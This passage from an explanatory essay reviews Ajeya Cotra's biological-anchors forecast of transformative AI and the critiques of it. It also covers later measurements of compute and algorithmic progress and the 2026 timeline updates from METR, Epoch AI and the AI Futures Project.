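- **Long:** 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year

Trainers can shorten the horizon by rewarding sensible intermediate steps instead of waiting for the final result. A model might also build long plans out of short pieces of reasoning. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about 20 minutes. Its fast tactics made up for its mediocre long-term strategy.

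Most jobs combine skills with different horizons. In one of Cotra's toy calculations, a fraction q of the training examples have the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have the next shortest, and so on. Nobody knew whether q was closer to 80% or 20%. At 80%, the average horizon is 15 minutes. At 20%, it is 4.4 years, and training takes about 150,000 times as much computation.

The genome anchor uses the same formula with long horizons but far fewer parameters. Evolution didn't adjust every synapse separately. It searched among genomes, and a human genome holds only about 750 megabytes. If AI developers could find an equally compact description of a learning system, they would need about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters instead of 3 × 10¹⁴. Cotra doubted that they could do so quickly. A mouse's genome is about as large as ours, so with one example per parameter, the video-game learner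 would take only

10¹¹ × 3,600 × 7.5 × 10⁸ ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP,

or about $3 million. Several groups had tried to build systems that learn this way, without much success, which she counted as evidence against the anchor.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time:

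10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) gives 10⁴⁵ for this anchor, which is 10,000 times the figure in Cotra's report.

### From a requirement to a date

To turn these estimates into dates, Cotra forecast the price of computation, the most that anyone would spend on a training run, and algorithmic progress. For each year, the model adds up

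weight of the anchor × probability that its requirement is affordable

over all six anchors.

The medium-horizon anchor shows how this works. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. The largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Algorithmic progress would halve the requirement every two years, up to a total reduction of 1,000-fold. If US GDP grows by 3% a year, a simplified calculation for 2045 gives:

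- FLOP per dollar: 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2⁸ ≈ 10²⁰
- spending: 1% of GDP ≈ $4 × 10¹¹
- affordable computation: 10²⁰ × 4 × 10¹¹ = 4 × 10³¹ FLOP
- required computation: 3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 1,000 = 3 × 10³¹ FLOP

The anchor's median requirement therefore becomes affordable in about 2045. The true requirement has a 50% chance of being below the median, so in that year the anchor contributes about 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percentage points, to the total probability. According to Epoch AI, the total probability across all anchors was about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Cotra gave 2050 as her median.

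Cotra based her assumption about algorithms mainly on a study of image recognition. Between 2012 and 2019, the training compute needed to match a well-known 2012 network fell 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose slower rates, with halving times of two to three and a half years depending on the anchor. She reasoned that researchers can directly improve their results on a standard image test, but not on a transformative task that no model can yet do. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on this part of the forecast.

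### Is evolution an upper bound?

Cotra put about a 90% chance on roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP being enough, partly because machines had already learned some abilities that animals evolved, such as recognising objects and controlling movement, with vastly less computation than evolution used. If evolution performed 10²⁵ FLOP/s, it would use as much computation in a hundredth of a second as AlphaStar's entire training did.

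Natural selection is also an inefficient way to search for intelligence. Population sizes depend on food and space, not on how many trials a search needs, and an intelligent animal can die by accident before it reproduces. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) adds that much of selection went into other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could avoid much of this waste. Shulman and Bostrom thought this might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but saw no good way to choose between those figures.

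Their own estimate assumed 10²⁴ insect neurons alive at any time, raised to 10²⁵ to include other animals, over a billion years. Simulating those billion years in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. (The low end looks like a mistake, since the inputs they list seem to give about 10³⁴.) A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the high end is roughly 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP in total, about 30 billion times Cotra's figure. Much of that gap comes from simulating each neuron in great detail.

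Both estimates also leave out the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a review of objections to the anchor, covers proposals for including it, which reach 10⁶⁰ FLOP if every molecule on Earth has to be simulated. Shulman and Bostrom think such extreme requirements are unlikely, because a world designed to reward reasoning should produce it more efficiently than a copy of nature would. That seems right, but the 10⁴¹ figure is still not a strict upper bound, because it assumes that an adequate environment takes little computation to simulate.

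### Did we just get lucky?

The anchor also assumes that evolution on Earth was a typical search. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in a million planets with conditions as good as Earth's. The people on that planet would still look back and see evolution succeed, just as we do, because nobody is around to observe the failures (an observation selection effect). A programmer who repeated the process might need a million attempts, which would take an expected 10⁶ × 10⁴¹ = 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

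Shulman and Bostrom consider two ways of reasoning from our existence to how easily intelligence evolves. Under the self-sampling assumption, you treat yourself as a random member of all the observers who exist. Every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, however rare that is, so our existence alone isn't evidence of whether it evolved easily. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also counts as evidence for theories that imply more observers. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that intelligence evolves on a tenth of suitable planets or on a millionth. The first theory implies 100,000 times as many planets with observers, so you should now favour it by 100,000 to 1.

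That argument makes the selection effect harmless, but many people are suspicious of it because it uses almost no biology. The alternative is to look for evidence that observers on a lucky planet wouldn't automatically find. Octopuses and crows are clever, for instance, and their last common ancestor was probably something like a flatworm. If complex learning evolved separately in both lines, it can't have needed extraordinary luck each time. But that ancestor's nervous system might have been unusually easy to improve, and the last step, from chimpanzee to human intelligence, happened only once. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence rules out many, but not all, of the ways in which intelligence could be extremely hard to evolve.

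### What can evolution reach in polynomial time?

Leslie Valiant, who had defined learnability in 1984, asked more generally in his 2009 paper *Evolvability* which abilities natural selection can produce with realistic numbers of generations and individuals. By "realistic" he meant polynomial in the size of the problem.

In his model, an organism follows a rule that gives a yes-or-no response to each situation, and an ideal rule gives the best response to each. An organism's fitness is the fraction of situations in which its response is ideal minus the fraction in which it isn't. Each generation produces a polynomial number of mutants, which live through a polynomial number of situations. If some mutants are noticeably fitter than their parent, one of them survives. Otherwise, one about as fit as the parent survives. A class of ideal rules is evolvable if this process gets as close as you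 like to any rule in the class within a polynomial number of generations.

Suppose an animal should flee when it senses both movement and a shadow, each of which is present half the time, independently of the other. An animal that flees from any movement responds correctly in three quarters of situations. If fitness is the share of correct responses minus the share of wrong ones, its fitness is 0.5. A mutant that flees only when it also senses a shadow has a fitness of 1. One that requires movement and rain, which is as common as a shadow but irrelevant, stays at 0.5. Selection can therefore find the right condition. Valiant proved that rules like this, which require several conditions to hold at once, are evolvable if all combinations of conditions are equally common.

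The parity game described earlier is not evolvable, because every wrong guess about the secret positions has a fitness of exactly 0, even if it is nearly right.

Valiant also showed that anything evolvable in this sense is learnable from examples in polynomial time. A learning program can examine each individual example, while selection responds only to an organism's overall success. This supports the idea that engineers should be able to do at least as well as evolution. But nobody has proved that the abilities of a human brain form an evolvable class, and a polynomial-time algorithm could still need 10⁴¹ FLOP or far more.

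### Does biology tell us anything about a different design?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written partly as imaginary conversations with forecasters, beginning with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had projected human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky objected mainly that the resources a biological system consumes are a very poor guide to what a machine built on other principles will consume. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that the computation required depends on what the designers know, and he expected new ideas to change it in ways that a smooth trend in algorithmic progress wouldn't capture.

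In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful for estimating the latest date by which AI is likely to arrive. If training a huge network with known methods would work and will be affordable by a certain date, better ideas can only make AI arrive sooner. Epoch AI similarly describes the date as a "soft upper bound".

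This answers the 20-watt example well, because Cotra claimed only that about as much computation as biology uses would probably be enough, not that a machine must use that much. But an upper bound can't justify the report's median of 2050, or its estimate of only 8% by 2030, because a different design might need much less computation than any of the anchors. The anchors also give an upper bound only if large-scale training would eventually work, and evidence from biology can't establish that.

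Yudkowsky's reasoning about dates was closer to Karnofsky's than their disagreement suggests. As Astral Codex Ten reconstructs it, either existing methods would produce AI early, or they would be slow and researchers would have decades to find better ones. Either way, AI would probably arrive before the 2050s.

### Do one or two inputs decide the answer?

The blogger Nostalgebraist made a different complaint, that the result of Cotra's elaborate model depended mostly on the assumption that computing power would keep getting cheaper. If it does, someone will eventually be able to afford even an absurd method such as repeating evolution. Astral Codex Ten replies that every forecast has background assumptions, and that it is still useful to work out when AI would arrive if they hold.

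An experiment with Cotra's model supports much of the complaint. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's anchors and replaced some of her other inputs with forecasts made in a 2022 tournament by "superforecasters", people with unusually good records of predicting events.

| Input | Cotra | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
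| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years on average | 8.4 years |
| Time for algorithmic progress to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| **Resulting median date** | **2050** | **About 2090** |

The median moved 40 years later even though the biological assumptions stayed the same, and the assumed growth of spending made the most difference. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives about a 35% probability of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves put it at under 4%.

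The choice of anchor affects the forecast date less than the spread between the anchors suggests. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that her combined distribution covers more than 20 powers of ten. But the computation available grows exponentially, so a large error in the requirement produces a modest error in the date. On Cotra's assumptions for the medium-horizon anchor, falling prices, rising spending and better algorithms together increase effective computation by a factor of about 2.6 a year at first. A requirement that is ten times too high then delays the forecast by less than two and a half years. After spending reaches its ceiling and algorithms stop improving, the same error delays it by seven or eight years. Astral Codex Ten notes that the high and low anchors roughly cancel out, so keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon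 of hours to days hardly changes the result.

Users can also choose inputs that produce the date they already expect. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to the value he found most plausible, and getting a median of around 2030. A critic asked why he didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, and that this was part of its purpose. That is a reasonable use of a model, but it means two people can agree on all the biology and still disagree by decades. A commenter on *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that an estimate with so many caveats is valuable as a private exercise but shouldn't be published.

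### Estimates without biology

In 2023 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed a "direct approach" based on the performance of language models rather than on biology. They asked how much training a model would need before people couldn't tell its writing from a human expert's, even over a text as long as a scientific paper. Such a model could presumably do much of the expert's intellectual work.

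The calculation uses a scaling law, a formula for how a model's errors shrink as it grows. DeepMind researchers had fitted one in 2022 to hundreds of training runs:

loss = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28.

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The constant 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because human writing isn't fully predictable.

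The rest of the loss is the average evidence each token of human text gives an ideal judge that a person, not the model, wrote it. If this is 0.01 nats per token, the judge needs about 220 tokens to reach odds of 9 to 1, since the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. People are worse judges, so they need more text.

Suppose a paper has 10,000 tokens and a human reader needs 50 times as much text as an ideal judge. The excess must then be about 0.011 or less, which the scaling law implies would take about 3 × 10³² FLOP with the best balance between parameters and data. If the reader needs only ten times as much text, the figure rises to about 10³⁷ FLOP. These illustrative figures fall in the same range as Cotra's neural-network anchors. They are also just as sensitive to a guess, because the required computation grows as roughly the 6.5th power of the length over which the model must fool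 the judge.

Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as an upper bound, because a model could do useful research without imitating a scientist's style perfectly. But the computation needed could still be higher. The estimate assumes the formula holds far beyond the training runs that DeepMind measured, and papers leave out most of the failed attempts that a researcher learns from. A model could also have a very low average loss and still make rare mistakes that ruin an experiment.

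In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems speeding up AI research, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten. The timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo and others, mostly doesn't use an estimate of required FLOP. One of its methods extrapolates the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The forecasters then estimate how long those tasks must become before an AI can match the best human programmers.

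This replaces a guess about biology with a guess about which tasks are enough, and the forecast still depends on the details. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* reports that correcting the main error the critic found would have delayed the forecasters' median date for a superhuman programmer by about nine months. The advantage is that anyone can check the trend against each new model, whereas nobody can measure how much computation evolution used.

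## How well have forecasts based on the brain's computing power done?

Forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict AI since the 1980s, so several of their predicted dates have passed. Early forecasters estimated how many operations per second it takes to run a mind, then predicted when a computer that fast would become affordable.

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec put the brain at 10¹³ operations per second. He raised this to 10¹⁴ in a 1998 article, *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999):

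10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶.

| Forecast | Predicted hardware | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10 million before 2010 | Virginia Tech built such a machine for about $5 million in 2003 |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ for $1,000 by 2030 | A $700 graphics card reached this in 2017 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ in cheap machines in the 2020s | A $1,600 graphics card came within 20% in 2022 |
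| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 in about 2019 | A $1,000 graphics card managed about 1.3 × 10¹³, or 1,500 times less |

These comparisons treat an instruction, a calculation and a FLOP as the same thing, which is only roughly right. But Moravec's forecasts of processing speed were very good. He did less well on memory. In 1998 he thought a mind would need about 100 terabytes, which is about 4,000 times what the 2022 card holds. Kurzweil's price forecast was far too optimistic. At the B200 price used earlier, $1,000 still buys only about 1/300 of the computing power he expected it to buy in 2019.

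Brain-level AI didn't arrive with fast hardware. When Virginia Tech switched on its machine in 2003, no program could reliably tell a cat from a dog. By 2017 a good graphics card could run programs that labelled photographs and translated text passably, but none that could hold a long, sensible conversation.

The early forecasts left out training compute. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. That would have taken almost 1,000 years on a machine with Moravec's original 10¹³ operations per second, and almost 100 years on one with 10¹⁴. So someone who owned a brain-speed computer in 2010 could have run a capable program but could not practically have trained one.

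Kurzweil separately predicted that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $10,000 on it. That prediction looks much better than his price forecast. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that judges in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The bet has stricter rules, under which three judges each question every candidate for two hours. If Kurzweil wins, cheap hardware won't be the reason, because companies now train and run their models in data centres that cost billions of dollars.

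### Cotra's growth rates

Cotra's 2020 forecast included training compute and gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Two years later she moved her own median to about 2040 and raised her probability of transformative AI by 2030 from about 8% to 15%. Nobody can fully score either forecast yet. But in February 2026 Astral Codex Ten wrote that current opinion ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, excluding people who expect today's methods to fail, and that a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible.

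The growth rates behind the forecast can now be checked against measurements. Together they give the growth in effective compute, which Epoch AI defines as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same ability with a third of the computation, effective compute triples on the same hardware. In 2025 John Crox used Epoch AI's measurements to publish a report card on Tom Davidson's extension of Cotra's model. The table gives the yearly multipliers that Astral Codex Ten takes from the report card. The forecast for physical computation is the forecast for effective compute divided by the forecast for algorithmic efficiency.

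| | Forecast by Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical computation in a training run | × 2.8 | × 3.6 |
| Algorithmic progress | × 1.3 | × 3.0 |
| **Effective compute** | **× 3.6** | **× 10.7** |

(The 2.6-fold rate worked out earlier is for one of Cotra's anchors after 2025, when she expected spending to grow more slowly.)

Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation. They underestimated the growth in physical computation because developers also began to train each model for longer. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the total error, measured in powers of ten.

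An error in a yearly multiplier compounds:

| After | × 3.6 a year | × 10.7 a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 | 10.7 | 3 |
| 3 years | 47 | 1,200 | 26 |
| 5 years | 600 | 140,000 | 230 |
| 10 years | 370,000 | 20 billion | 54,000 |

The choice of growth rate moves the forecast date by about ten years. Astral Codex Ten gives the median requirement across all of Cotra's anchors as 10³⁵ FLOP, about 11.5 powers of ten more than GPT-3 used in 2020. Starting from GPT-3, effective compute would reach that level in about 21 years (2041) if it grew 3.6-fold a year, or about 11 years (2031) if it grew 10.7-fold. Cotra's own median was later than 2041 because she expected spending to reach a ceiling and algorithms to stop improving.

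The image-recognition study behind Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress implied that algorithms improved by a factor of about 1.7 a year, which she reduced to about 1.3. The measured rate for frontier models is about 3, so even the unadjusted figure would have been too low. According to Astral Codex Ten, the rate can differ tenfold between tasks. Matching a 2012 image-recognition network was an easy task on which researchers had already found most of the efficiency gains, while the newest models still had plenty of room for improvement.

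The quantum contests had a similar lesson, since Google's 10,000-year estimate for Sycamore also fell mainly because of better algorithms.

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised this part of Cotra's model in 2022 because it used single values instead of ranges for the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in prices. He argued that this made the model overconfident, and he also expected faster algorithmic progress. A wide range for that rate alone would have put much more probability on dates around 2030.

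### Do corrected inputs give 2030?

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model gives a date of about 2030 once Crox puts in the measured growth rates. The new rates explain only part of the change, since on their own they moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox also lowered the training requirement. Davidson had used 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, a figure in the range of Cotra's anchors. Crox started from the best models of late 2024, which he put at about 10²⁷ FLOP in the same units, and guessed that they could already do 2.5% of the work in AI research and development. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% takes about a million times more effective compute. Together, these assumptions give a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, roughly 5,000 times lower than Davidson's.

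The 2030 date depends partly on replacing Cotra's biological estimate with a judgement about current models, so it doesn't show that her biological estimate was right and only her growth rates were wrong. That judgement is very uncertain, and Crox's scenarios range from full automation by the end of 2026, which is now almost ruled out, to the mid-2030s.

### How fast are algorithms improving now?

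Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Anson Ho and colleagues put many benchmarks on one scale of ability and estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year.

A single multiplier doesn't show that some methods help only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers, in which a new network design saves 10% of the computation in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. Measuring progress on large runs will then give a much higher rate than measuring it on small ones.

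New evidence about the balance between hardware and algorithms came on 4 December, when Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable available, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) writes in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, that Anthropic has confirmed this figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. A commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

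Cotra expected $1 billion to buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest training run of 2025. Most of the 2026 Claude models used less than a quarter of that. This is also hard to reconcile with Astral Codex Ten's February account, which credited the improvement since 2020 mainly to giant data centres.

But better algorithms also depend on hardware, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A single training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs a small fraction of that $10 billion. The rest goes on other training runs, experiments and running models for customers.

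Progress may also have accelerated this year. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing some of the research. Doubling the pace squares the yearly multiplier, so if effective compute had been growing 10.7-fold a year, it would now grow about 114-fold.

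Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may instead have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length, and Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. If this explanation is right, Anthropic's progress jumped once to a faster but steady rate, and there is less reason to expect AI to keep speeding up its own development.

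OpenAI's data show a different change. The company published the loss of 13 models at predicting text, and Cotra (now at METR), Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Reasoning training can't explain this directly, because the loss was measured before any reinforcement learning. But the test text came from OpenAI's own code, so the models may have improved less on other kinds of text, and a falling loss can reflect larger training runs as well as better algorithms.

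### Current models against the anchors

Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms, so a fair comparison with today's models has to account for six years of algorithmic progress. Over that time, a threefold gain each year compounds to a factor of about 730, and Ho's sixfold gain to about 47,000. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 therefore corresponds to one trained with between 7 × 10²⁸ and 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP using 2020 algorithms.

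| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | 2026 model, threefold progress | 2026 model, sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 7 times more than enough | 470 times more than enough |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 140 times too little | 2 times too little |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 41,000 times too little | 640 times too little |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 410,000 times too little | 6,400 times too little |
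| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 1.4 billion times too little | 21 million times too little |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 1.4 trillion times too little | 21 billion times too little |

Current models have therefore passed the lifetime anchor on either assumption. The anchor is based on the 10²⁴ operations a brain performs by age 32, a number that models passed in 2022. If a lifetime of brain computation were enough to train brain-level AI with 2020 methods, such AI should exist by now.

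How well AI models perform compared with people depends on the task. Models have proved theorems that specialists had failed to prove for decades, including the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, but they do worse at ordinary office work. Epoch AI tested six models on jobs its own staff do, such as planning research and designing graphics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people.

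Models can do some of this work, however. In tests that Epoch published in October, the top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% against its criteria (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In February, AI had failed every task when an Epoch researcher tried to automate his own job. These results come from one small organisation, but they make it hard to call current models brain-level across the full range of cognitive work.

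The long-horizon anchor looks too high for a different reason. Cotra's default horizon was about a year, whereas today's models learn mostly by predicting the next word, and then by reinforcement learning on longer tasks. Yet they often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The length of these tasks is a different quantity from Cotra's horizons, although Astral Codex Ten treats it as a direct test of them. A model can learn from feedback after every word and then use what it has learned on a task that lasts all day. The models' success is therefore evidence that such work doesn't require year-long training examples, but it doesn't show that short ones are enough for running a company.

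### Right anchors or good luck?

On one reading of this record, Cotra got the difficult part right. She predicted that AI would improve steadily as effective compute grew, and it did. Yudkowsky had expected new ideas to break any such trend. Astral Codex Ten finds only one important change in the trend since 2020, in 2024, when developers began letting models think for longer before answering, and considers it too small to count as the kind of break he meant. On this reading, the anchors gave about the right compute requirement, and one badly researched input made the forecast date wrong.

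The other reading is that the anchors cover such a wide range, with medians from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, that one of them would look reasonably close almost whenever brain-level AI arrived. Suppose a developer trains the first such model in 2029 with 10²⁷ FLOP. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year since 2020, the same training would have taken 2 × 10³¹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms, which is almost exactly the short-horizon anchor. If they have become six times as efficient each year, it would have taken 10³⁴ FLOP, which is close to the medium-horizon anchor. The same event would seem to confirm either anchor, depending on a rate of progress that researchers can't measure to within a factor of two.

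An accurate date wouldn't prove that the estimated compute requirement was right either. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, even a requirement that is 1,000 times too high delays the forecast date by only about three years.

Astral Codex Ten leaves open whether the method worked or was lucky. The evidence is stronger for Cotra's way of extrapolating than for her anchors. The lifetime anchor now looks too low for AI that can do the whole range of human work, and the long-horizon and evolution anchors look far too high. The remaining range still spans several powers of ten, and nothing observed so far shows that the answer falls inside it because the biological comparisons were sound rather than because her estimates were so broad.

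### What timeline models use in 2026

Some later models kept Cotra's structure but stopped using biology to estimate the computing requirement. Epoch AI's model projects spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress much as hers did, but takes the computing requirement from the "direct approach" described earlier.

The AI Futures Project, where Daniel Kokotajlo works, has moved further away from forecasts based on the brain's computing power. It forecasts milestones in automating AI development, such as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) relied mainly on METR's measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI can complete to estimate when this would happen. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028,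 partly because that length was growing faster than he had assumed.

That summer the group added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that the milestone would need a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028. The inputs are easier to check than the computation used by evolution, but they rely heavily on programmers' own reports, which may be exaggerated.

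In November METR's assessment changed the group's forecasts again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without it. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large an effect by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model. If METR is right, they too had underestimated the rate of progress. Assuming no deliberate slowdown, all of them now expect that at some point in 2027 a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

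These dates rest on a few months of data and, above all, on an assessment whose main evidence is secret. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic's speed-up came from reasoning training, the case for 2027 is considerably weaker. The group's simpler methods extrapolate the share of research tasks that AI can do, the speed-up it gives researchers, and its "research taste" (its skill at choosing which experiments to run). The methods listed in the update still use people as the standard of comparison, but none starts from the number of operations a brain performs.
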